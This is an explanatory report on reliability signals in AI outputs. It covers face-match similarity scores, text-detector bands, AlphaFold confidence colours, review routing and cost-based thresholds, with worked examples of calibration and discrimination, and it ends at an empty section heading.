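# Error warnings and confidence zones built into AI outputs

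## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Many AI products attach a reliability signal to their outputs, such as a number, a percentage, a coloured band or a label like "low confidence". Some products also act on the signal, releasing high-scoring outputs immediately and sending doubtful ones to a person. Face search, document processing, medical imaging and question-answering systems all have versions of this, and people often cite the signals as a safeguard against software that gives wrong outputs with no visible sign of error.

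In a police face search, for example, an operator might upload a frame from a shop's security camera. The software compares it with a database of several million photographs and returns a candidate with a score of 0.82. The operator then has to decide whether that score justifies an interview, only a closer look at the two photographs, or nothing.

The natural reading is an 82% chance that the two photographs show the same person, and that reading is wrong. The number is a similarity score: a measure, on the system's own scale, of how close two items are. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a distance between the two lists. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the body that advises the US government on science, warns against treating the result as a probability or a "percentage match", because every developer picks its own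 scale. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, but others run from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3, or from 0.6 to 0.9. On the last of these, 0.82 lies about three quarters of the way up. For a developer who pushes true matches towards 1 and everything else towards 0, it would be an odd in-between value. (A commercial manual, Innovatrics' *Matching explained*, likewise warns that its 0-to-100 score is not a percentage.)

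A high similarity score does not prove that two photographs show the same person. When testers put a photograph of one of two adult sisters among photographs of 12 million unrelated people and searched with a photograph of the other, every algorithm returned the first sister as the most similar face. A low score is just as ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can produce one.

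The meaning of a score also depends on how the police have configured the search. A threshold is the score at which a system changes what it does, for example from hiding a candidate to showing one. The system's owner sets it, often on the vendor's recommendation. A casino looking for known cheats needs a high threshold, because most of its patrons are not in the database. Criminal investigators usually use no threshold, so the software returns the most similar faces it can find, whether or not the person they want is in the database. A candidate who scores 0.82 may therefore be first on the list only because the other faces in the database were less similar.

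The human reviewer is then the only filter, and a long list gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. The National Academies calculate that someone who wrongly accepts just 1% of non-matching faces has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one in a list of 50 (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.4). The score doesn't always help. The US standards institute, NIST (2019), found in tests that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved considerably since then, though poor photographs still cause problems.

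### The claim and its three parts

The strongest case for these signals is that users don't have to trust the software blindly. Its makers report a confidence score for each output and mark the range in which outputs are doubtful, so users can rely on the high-scoring outputs and check the rest.

This argument has no canonical author, and pieces of it appear in design manuals, developer guides and research papers. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers of AI products, sets the goal that users should know when to trust a prediction and when to use their own judgement. Box's *Metadata confidence level*, a guide to software that extracts data from documents, describes the software's score as an estimate of how likely a value is to be correct. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) give the most careful version in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*.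 They argue that estimates of uncertainty can help people understand when to trust a model, provided the estimates are well calibrated and reach people in a form they can use.

That proviso carries most of the weight. The claim bundles together three separate claims:

- Developers build such signals into their products.
- The signals track error, so that low-scoring outputs really are wrong more often than high-scoring ones.
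- The signals protect people, who act on fewer wrong outputs with the signal than they would without it.

A product manual can be enough to establish whether a signal exists, but to find out whether the signal tracks error, somebody has to collect outputs whose correct answers are known and compare them with the scores. Apple tells developers in its design guidance to make exactly this check, and advises them not to convey confidence at all if they are unsure how their values relate to the quality of the results.

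Protection is even harder to establish because it depends on what people do. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject recommending a model for use on the basis of good statistics alone. A model's scores may match outcomes well, but that doesn't show that surgeons should consult it. A signal can even do harm. Google PAIR warn that a misleadingly high confidence value may cause users to accept a result blindly. Conversely, a crude warning that tracks error poorly might, at least in principle, still protect people if it made them stop and check the output.

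The evidence has to come from several sources. Mathematical theory can show what a score could guarantee and under what assumptions, while benchmark tests show how closely a system's scores tracked its errors on a particular set of cases. Experiments and clinical studies can show whether people decide better with the signal than without it. Police and university records show what happened when people received warnings in ordinary work, though seldom how often it happened.

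### Ten answers and their scores

In an invented example that illustrates the terms, a program answers ten questions about a company's contracts and attaches a confidence score to each answer. A confidence score is a number that a product presents as a sign of how likely an output is to be right, whether or not anyone has checked the score's accuracy. Five answers get 0.8 and five get 0.4. A lawyer checks all ten and finds six right, four of those scored 0.8 and two of those scored 0.4.

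The table sets out these scores under "Graded", next to two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Answers | Lawyer's finding | Graded | Flat | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 6 and 7 | Right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which something is true. Here it is the share of answers that are right before filtering, six in ten. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The graded scores are calibrated because four of the five answers scored 0.8 are right (80%), as are two of the five scored 0.4 (40%).

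*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states that calibrated scores must average out to the base rate, and the graded scores do average 0.6. Comparing the average score with the base rate is therefore an easy way to detect lost calibration. If the company moves the program to harder contracts, where only three answers in ten are right, and the scores still average 0.6, they are no longer calibrated, even if an earlier test found that they were.

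The example puts the ten answers into two groups because, if each different score had its own group, every group would hold a single answer and its observed accuracy could only be 0% or 100%. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that this effect can make even a predictor that reports the true probabilities look badly calibrated on a finite sample. Ten answers are also far too few for a real test. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted answers.

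If the company sets a threshold of 0.7 and accepts every output above it without review, coverage (the share of outputs accepted this way) is 50%. One of the five accepted answers is wrong, so the error rate is 20%, compared with 40% for all ten. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would reduce coverage to zero. There would then be no error rate to report, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats this case as undefined. An error rate means little without its coverage, because a vendor can often lower the error rate by having the system answer less.

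The company might add a lower threshold at 0.2 and discard anything beneath it. The range between the two thresholds is the caution zone, where the system flags an output, withholds it or sends it for checking. Routing is the rule that sends each output to automatic acceptance, human review or rejection according to its score. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing breast cancer that calls in a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If its confidence scores are too low, the doctor wastes time on cases the system had right, and if they are too high, patients get treatment they do not need or miss treatment they do.

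In the contract example, all five answers scored 0.4 go to the lawyer, and three of them are wrong. If the lawyer catches all three, one error remains among the ten answers instead of four. The remaining error is answer 5, a confidently wrong output, which means a wrong output whose score puts it outside the caution zone, so it is not flagged. This error is consistent with calibration, since a score of 0.8 implies that about one answer in five will be wrong. If a tired lawyer approves everything in the pile, all four errors remain. This is overreliance, the acceptance of AI outputs that are wrong, and it happens here with the same scores and routing.

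### Calibrated and useless

Suppose instead that the program gives every answer the average, 0.6. Six of the ten answers are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the lawyer decide which answers to review. Any threshold below 0.6 accepts all ten answers, including the four errors, and any threshold above 0.6 sends all ten for review.

Statisticians have known about this for decades. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, uses a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall average to show that calibration and informativeness are different things. Hartline and colleagues prove something more awkward for anyone who chooses a product on its calibration figures: on the standard measures of calibration error, replacing a set of predictions with their average never makes the result worse and often makes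 it better. (They designed a new measure to remove that incentive.)

The flat score lacks discrimination, which here means how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, not demographic bias. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) defines a predictor with no discrimination as one that always equals the overall average. One way to measure discrimination is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, counting a tie as half. The example has 24 pairs. Under the graded scores, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 10, which gives 17 out of 24, or about 0.71. The flat score ties every pair and gets 0.5, which is no better than chance, while a perfect ranking would get 1.

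A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its ranking of patients unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would appear to be safe. The inflated scores in the table rank the ten answers exactly as the graded scores do, so they also get 0.71, but they average 0.94 when only 60% of the answers are right. All ten answers now pass the threshold of 0.7. Accuracy is different from both discrimination and calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

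How much the lack of calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. A company that had tested the inflated scores could move its threshold to 0.95 and get the same split that the graded scores gave. For routing, then, a good ranking and a tested threshold are enough. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) goes further and calls calibration the wrong target for routing. The study used software that traces blood vessels in retinal images. The best pairing of an uncertainty estimate with a routing rule removed about 80% of errors while sending a quarter of the pixels for review. The wrong pairing, with the same model and images, achieved less than a third of that reduction.

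Calibration is essential when a person takes the number literally, or sets a threshold by weighing one kind of mistake against another. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% because they weighed the harms differently. All of them were relying on a score of 10% to mean that about one in ten women with that score has a malignant tumour. The operator with the face match at 0.82 cannot do that calculation, because 0.82 is a similarity score, and its chance of being right is unknown until somebody has run searches with known answers and counted how often matches with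 that score were correct.

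## What developers document in their products

Manuals and help pages show that many specialised products include error warnings or confidence signals, and developers often describe them in detail. The descriptions differ most on what a score means, which matters to an operator looking at a 0.82 match. Depending on the product, the number may be the chance that the output is right, a degree of resemblance, a share of a document or a rate of false alarms.

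### Face matching and age estimation

Some face-matching companies tie their scores to a false positive rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. Innovatrics' *iFace SDK matching score threshold* defines the score as −10 times the base-10 logarithm of that rate. At a threshold of 30, the rate is about one in 1,000, and at 40 it is about one in 10,000. Each ten-point increase cuts false matches tenfold, so raising the threshold from 40 to 80 cuts them by a factor of 10,000.

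Innovatrics' SmartFace platform, which compares faces in video with watchlists, has a default threshold of 40 that customers can change. This threshold corresponds to one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and each search compares a face with every face in the database. With 100,000 faces in the database, that rate implies about ten false matches per search.

The right threshold therefore depends on the size of the database. Innovatrics' *Accuracy* reports the company's own measurements with its default algorithm. To keep false matches to one search in 1,000, a customer needs a threshold of about 62 for 100,000 images and about 80 for 1.7 million. The stricter threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database, 8.5% for the larger one compared with 1.1% for the smaller one. The formula would put the thresholds at about 80 and 92, which is higher than needed in this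 case. Innovatrics warns that the formula is based on general data and that customers will get different rates on their own data.

Other companies use quite different scales. The table compares Innovatrics' scale with those in Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Digital Barriers' *What is the match score and what should my threshold be?*, Smile ID's *What are confidence values?* and *CompareFaces*, the reference page for a function that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells.

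| Maker | Scale | Default or suggested threshold | What the maker says the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics | 0 to 100 | 40 | Similarity on a logarithmic scale, not a percentage |
| Aware | Each point cuts false matches tenfold | 4.0 | An expected false match rate, one in 10,000 at 4.0 |
| Digital Barriers | −1 to 1, in practice −0.1 to 0.85 | 0.6 | Similarity, not a percentage |
| Smile ID | 0% to 100% | Agreed with each customer | Confidence in the match, tied to the probability of a false one |
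| AWS | 0% to 100% | 80% | How closely the two faces match |

A threshold of 4.0 in Aware's product and one of 40 in Innovatrics' nominally correspond to the same false match rate. Digital Barriers describes its default threshold of 0.6 as very high because scores ordinarily reach only about 0.85, but anyone who read 0.6 as 60% would think it lax.

The AWS function returns two easily confused percentages for each matching face. One is the similarity score. The other, labelled "Confidence", is the estimated likelihood that the software has detected a face at all. A match with a similarity of 81% could have a confidence of 99.9%, but the higher figure would not indicate whose face it was.

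Amazon's advice on the threshold has also varied. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress against a criminal database at the default threshold of 80% and published the false matches. GCN (2018) quotes Amazon's reply that 80% was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that it guided police to use at least 95%. An AWS post recommends 99% where accurate matches are important, such as in law enforcement. *About-Face*, by the US watchdog group POGO, cites an earlier Amazon post describing a police client's system with a threshold of 85%. It also reports that Amazon had worked with police in Washington County, Oregon, on a system that returned candidates however low their scores. The default is still 80%, and customers can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100. AWS now recommends human review before any decision that affects a person's rights,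 privacy or access to services.

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets out definitions for forces in England and Wales, defines an alert in live facial recognition as a similarity score above a configurable threshold. An officer then decides whether to approach the person. A score just below the threshold produces no alert, so there is no caution zone, and nobody reviews the people the software missed.

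Software that estimates a person's age from a photograph has a caution zone measured in years. A shop that may sell alcohol to anyone aged 18 or older can set the software to pass only people it estimates to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for identification. British shop staff have long done this by eye, under the name Challenge 25. With this seven-year buffer, a 17-year-old gets through only if the software overestimates their age by about eight years. A 22-year-old whose age it estimates correctly still has to show identification, so the shop can narrow the buffer if it is willing to accept more sales to minors. The buffer is easier to reason about than a similarity score because years are a familiar unit, but choosing its size still requires knowing how large the software's errors are.

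### Text detectors

Turnitin, whose software many schools and universities use to check students' work, has two scores that are easy to confuse. The older one is the similarity score, the percentage of a paper's words that match text in Turnitin's database. Turnitin's guide for students lists yellow for 25% to 49%, orange for 50% to 74% and red for 75% and above. Below 25%, Feedback Studio uses blue for no matching text and green for anything up to 24%, while two other Turnitin products use green for none and blue for up to 24%. *View Turnitin’s Similarity Reports*, a guide from Texas Christian University, instead divides the scale into equal steps of 20 points, so a paper with 78% matching text is orange there but red in Turnitin's scheme.

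None of these colours shows how likely it is that a student cheated. Turnitin tells students that it does not check for plagiarism and that no fixed score is acceptable everywhere. In one of its examples, Eric obtains Jane's paper and submits it first, scoring 25%. Jane, who wrote it, submits it a few days later and scores 100%. Both scores correctly measure matching text, but a teacher who treated red as a warning of misconduct would suspect Jane instead of Eric.

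The second score concerns AI writing. The model that Turnitin introduced for English in October 2026 gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels every sentence above a set threshold as AI. The report shows the percentage of evaluated sentences with that label, so a report of 60% does not mean there is a 60% chance that the student used AI. Teachers and administrators can see the score, but students can see it only if a teacher shares the report. Administrators can switch the feature off.

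Turnitin treats low scores from its AI detector as a caution zone. In May 2023, THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* reported that the company was adding an asterisk to scores below 20%, where it had found more false positives. Since July 2024, Turnitin has also hidden the number and the highlighted sentences for scores from 1% to 19%. Teachers see that the software found something, but not how much or where. This protects students from weak evidence by withholding it, instead of sending the paper for a closer look.

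Turnitin aims to give AI-writing scores of 20% or more to fewer than 1% of papers written entirely by people. A university that received 50,000 such papers in a year could still have up to 500 flagged. Turnitin tests each new model on 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. To keep false positives low, it accepts that it will miss some AI text, and it says that a paper scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI text. It also says that the score should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

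OpenAI's own detector had more elaborate bands and lasted less than six months. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, January 2023) announced it as a free tool that sorted each text into one of five categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* gives the cut-offs and the share of human and AI texts that fell into each category on a "challenge set" of English texts. The last column of the table shows how often each label would be attached to AI text if half of all texts were AI-written.

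| Label | Classifier's score | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | AI-written, in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 29% |
| Unlikely AI | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| Possibly AI | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 57% |
| Likely AI | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 74% |

Half of the human-written texts fell in the caution zone. In an even mix of human and AI texts, 40% of those labeled "unlikely" would be AI-written, the same share as for "unclear". In the same mix, the label for the highest scores, those above 0.98, would be right only 74% of the time. In a class where one essay in ten was AI-written, that label would be right about 24% of the time, because most of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

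The detector did much better on more familiar material, scoring 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set. These scores use the pairwise measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. OpenAI published a warning with the tool that such classifiers are poorly calibrated on text unlike their training data and can be extremely confident in a wrong prediction. It also set the thresholds to keep false positives low and advised against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. The graded labels, caution zone and candid documentation did not make up for a score that barely separated the two kinds of text on hard cases, and OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023, citing its low rate of accuracy.

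### Confidence bands for protein structures

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold database, explains in its training page *pLDDT* that the score estimates how well the predicted structure around that amino acid would agree with one found by experiment. The score has a more definite meaning than most of those above because researchers can determine the structure in a laboratory and measure the agreement.

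The AlphaFold database divides its confidence scores into four bands. Above 90 ("very high"), both the protein's backbone and its side chains are typically accurate. From 70 to 90 ("confident"), the backbone is usually right but some side chains are out of place. Scores from 50 to 70 are "low", and those below 50 are "very low". AlphaFold still displays a structure for the lowest band, and the researcher decides whether to use it.

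A very low score may mean either that the region has no fixed shape to predict or that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict its shape. High scores can also mislead. A protein called 4E-BP2 folds into a helix only when it binds to a partner, yet AlphaFold, whose training data included the bound structure, predicts the helix with high confidence for the protein on its own. The score also covers only local structure, so two parts of a protein can each score above 90 while their positions relative to each other are wrong. To assess relative positions, users need a second measure, which EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines as the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of one amino acid when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another.

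Colouring the bands can also make a small difference in score look like a large one. The database shows scores from 70 to 90 in light blue and scores from 50 to 70 in yellow, so a 71 looks the same as an 89 and quite different from a 69. UCSF's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (2026), from the university team behind a widely used program for viewing proteins, discourages this scheme because it makes scores just over 70 look deceptively more confident than those just under. ChimeraX blends its colours gradually instead. The objection applies to any product that turns a continuous score into a few colours, although a gradual scale is harder to use for a yes-or-no decision.

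### Where middling scores go

Document-reading software comes closest to the contract example, where a program accepts some answers and a lawyer checks the rest. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* states that a confidence of 0.95 on a field, such as the total on an invoice, means the prediction is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20, which amounts to a claim that the scores are calibrated. Microsoft suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or flag it for human review, and lets them choose the threshold.

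The details are less tidy. Some fields have no confidence score. Those that do may need more than one, because finding the right place on a page is a different task from reading what is printed there. Microsoft says that the field score reflects confidence in the position of a value, and it tells customers to check the score for reading the text as well. A program could be almost certain that it had found the invoice total and still misread a smudged 3 as an 8. (In a version released in late 2024, field scores for custom models began to take the word scores into account.)

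Amazon sold human review of AI outputs as a service. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes software that sends low-confidence outputs, or a random sample of outputs, to human reviewers. According to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract*, customers of Textract, Amazon's document reader, can have people check a particular field every time it appears, or only when its confidence score falls within a range they choose. Random sampling and checking every instance can catch wrong outputs that have high confidence scores, which a rule that sends only low-confidence outputs to reviewers would miss.

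Amazon and Google have both scaled back their human review services. AWS closed its service to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS's *HumanLoopConfig* notes that review requests to the document reader now fail for any account that was not already a customer. Google Cloud announced that a similar feature of its document software, which had filters based on confidence thresholds, would no longer be available after 16 January 2025. A thread on Google's developer forum, *HITL alternative?*, quotes the notice advising customers to work with a partner company instead. New customers who want human review must build it or buy it elsewhere, since a confidence score alone does not send an output to a reviewer.

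In payment fraud detection, the provider still supplies both the score and the routing. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a risk score from 0 to 99 for each payment. By default, a score of 65 or above is "elevated" and 75 or above is "high". Stripe blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated ones, though businesses on some plans can queue these for review. According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, payments marked for review continue to authorisation, so the bank may approve a payment before anyone reviews it. If the risk check breaks down, Stripe marks the risk as "unknown", and in its sample record of such a case the payment goes through.

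Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* defines the classic risk score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning. The company is now phasing out the default rule that blocks payments based on this score. Businesses instead choose to maximise protection, maximise revenue or balance the two, and Stripe's models set the thresholds, temporarily blocking more payments when they detect an attack. Once a business makes that choice, it cannot restore the old default rule, though it can still set a custom threshold for one of the newer scores or write its own rules. The automatic system may well stop more fraud, but because its thresholds change, Stripe can block a payment one week and allow one with the same score the next, which makes it harder for a business to learn from experience how to interpret a given score.

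For a small subset of payments, Stripe also deliberately shows businesses a different score from the one its model produced, to measure how well its models perform. Some experiment like this is hard to avoid, because if the system blocked every payment scored above 75, nobody would find out how many were legitimate.

### Chatbots and the EU AI Act

General chatbots have usually offered much less. In 2025 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each displayed a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The notice was the same whether an answer was correct or invented, so it could not help users decide which answers to check. When these chatbots search the web, they also link to sources, which let readers check a statement but don't indicate how much it needs checking. Google went somewhat further in 2023 by giving its chatbot, then called Bard, a button that compared statements in an answer with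 search results. It highlighted a statement in green if it found similar content, and in orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. This is a reliability signal for individual statements, but it measures agreement with web pages, and users have to request it.

The difference is partly due to the type of output. An invoice total has one correct value, so a single score can cover it. A 500-word chatbot answer may contain thirty separate statements, some right and some wrong, and a reader could not tell from one score for the whole answer which statements to doubt.

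Products with detailed manuals are also a poor guide to how common error warnings and confidence zones are, because companies that build these signals have a reason to write about them. A reliable estimate would require sampling AI products without regard to whether they have such signals, then counting the ones that do.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk systems to give some information about accuracy, but not a score on each output. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that may affect it. A provider could meet that requirement with a few figures in a manual. The Act classes many uses of AI in biometric identification, education, hiring and medical devices as high-risk. It expressly excludes software for detecting financial fraud from the credit-scoring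 entry in its list of high-risk uses, so a system like Stripe's would not become high-risk under that entry.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and can disregard or override it. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

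None of these duties is in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Until then, buyers depend mostly on what companies choose to publish, and even a frank manual leaves them with work to do. Innovatrics tells customers to validate its thresholds on their own images. Turnitin's rate of under 1% comes from its own tests, on papers that students and academics wrote before ChatGPT existed. A manual can describe a review queue that no one has staffed, and a teacher may never read the instruction not to rely on a score alone. Microsoft's 19 in 20 defines what the score should mean, but each customer still has to check it on its own invoices.

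## What theory says a score can guarantee

Suppose a customer has done that checking and found that invoice totals with a confidence of 0.95 are right 19 times out of 20. Whether that is good enough to skip the human check depends on two costs. A separate branch of statistics offers guarantees that don't require trusting the scores, though they cover less than they seem to.

### Deriving the caution zone from costs

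Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He weighted errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best system under those weights. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model that researchers now call Chow's rule.

Let C be the cost of a wrong answer, r the cost of a review and p the chance that an output is right. Accepting the output costs nothing if it is right and C if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p)C. A review costs r, assuming for the moment that reviewers never make mistakes. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than r, which rearranges to:

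p > 1 − r/C

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, an output should skip review only if its chance of being right is above 0.95. Accepting an output with a 0.9 chance of being right would cost 10 on average, so it should go to a reviewer. Accepting one with a 0.98 chance would cost only 2, so it can skip review.

In the contract example, the company accepted everything above 0.7. That threshold makes sense if a review costs 30% as much as an error. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the lawyer should read all ten answers, because accepting even those scored 0.8 costs an average of 20 each. Any default threshold implies a ratio between the two costs, and a vendor seldom knows a particular customer's ratio.

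Reviewers do make mistakes, of course. If the answer after review is wrong at a rate e, whatever the software's answer was, a review costs r + eC on average and the bar becomes:

p > 1 − r/C − e

With e = 0.1, the threshold for review falls from 0.95 to 0.85. An output with a 0.9 chance of being right is now better left unreviewed, because the company would pay 5 for a review and still have a 10% chance of error. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a case should go to an expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. They also warn that simple rules based on the model's score can fail when the experts are specialised, since e then varies from case to case.

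The kind of mistake a reviewer makes also matters. If a reviewer never spoils a right answer but approves one wrong answer in ten, review still removes 90% of the errors, and the bar drops only to about 0.944 (1 − 5/90). If the reviewer approves half of the wrong answers, the bar drops to 0.90. If the reviewer approves everything, as the tired lawyer does, review is never worthwhile.

A yes/no question produces three zones. If p is now the chance that the true answer is yes, answering "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p and answering "no" is wrong with probability p, so the same comparison applies to both answers. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the software should answer "yes" above 0.95, answer "no" below 0.05 and send everything in between, the caution zone, to a person. This zone narrows as reviews become more expensive and disappears once a review costs half as much as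 an error, because the more likely answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

The zone doesn't have to be symmetrical. If a false alarm costs 20, a missed tumour costs 500 and a review costs 5, the software should answer "yes" when the score is above 0.75 but "no" only when it is below 0.01.

All of this assumes that p is a true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that p cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. In the contract example, five answers have inflated scores of 0.98, above the 0.95 threshold, but one is wrong. Accepting them therefore costs an average of 20 each, while reviewing them would have cost 5 each.

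The scores only have to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### One match score, two base rates

The police operator cannot use the similarity score in Chow's rule because it is not a value of p. To convert it to one, the operator needs information about the searches as well as the faces.

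In an invented example, a police force runs 1,000 searches at a fixed threshold. When the person sought is in the database, the software returns a match 95% of the time, and for simplicity that match is always the right person. When the person is not in the database, the software returns a match 5% of the time. The table shows the results for two base rates.

| | 20% of people sought are in the database | 2% are in the database |
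|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 200 | 20 |
| Right matches | 190 | 19 |
| People not in the database | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong matches | 40 | 49 |
| Share of matches that are right | 83% (190 of 230) | 28% (19 of 68) |

The software, the threshold and both error rates are the same in the two columns, but a match is probably right in the first and probably wrong in the second.

The calculation is simpler in odds. A match is 19 times as likely when the person is in the database as when they are not (95% divided by 5%), so each match multiplies the starting odds by 19. Starting odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 19 to 49. A match would meet Chow's bar of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, only if at least half of the people sought were in the database. At a base rate of 2%, the force would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1% without losing any correct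 matches.

A developer can measure the multiplier of 19 in a laboratory. The starting odds depend on whom a police force searches for and whose photographs it holds, and they may differ between burglary and fraud cases in the same town. A developer therefore cannot give the probability that a match is correct without assuming those odds.

### Rescaling repairs calibration but not ranking

When a product does present its scores as probabilities, they can be badly calibrated, or they can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A formula from weather forecasting measures the two faults separately. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition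 for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives in a few lines:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating these terms starts with grouping the outputs by score. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's score and its actual accuracy, so lower is better despite the name, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and no scoring method can change it.

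For the ten contract answers, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The three sets of scores compare as follows.

| Scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded (0.8 and 0.4) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Flat (0.6 for all) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Inflated (0.98 and 0.90) | 0.141 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.341 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which means it beats repeating the base rate. The inflated scores fail this test and do worse than the flat ones.

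The inflated scores are also easy to repair. Once the company has checked enough answers to know the accuracy of each group, it can replace 0.98 with 0.8 and 0.90 with 0.4. The reliability term then drops to zero, and the inflated scores become the graded ones. The flat scores can't be repaired this way because all ten answers have the same score, so any formula the company applies to it will give all ten the same new score. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, say more generally that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution.

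A score can have high resolution and still rank outputs badly, because resolution ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns 0 to everything true and 1 to everything false. It has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability. A developer who noticed could reverse the scale, but ordinary rescaling preserves the order of the outputs and would leave the ranking backwards.

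Routing depends on the order of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. In the contract example, the ideal system could accept five answers without an error, whereas the graded scores let one error through. The accuracy gap at 50% coverage is therefore 20 percentage points. Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot close this gap, because the top half would still contain the same five answers.

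In practice, "never" needs a small qualification. The most common repair, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. When there are more than two possible answers, this can slightly change the order of cases, and Rabanser and Papernot cite studies that found small gains from it. Methods that sort scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, because they create ties. In their own tests on a standard set of images with 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration substantially but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, narrowed it the most. (Maganti likewise found no improvement in routing from temperature scaling on the retinal images.)

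### A margin of error with a proof

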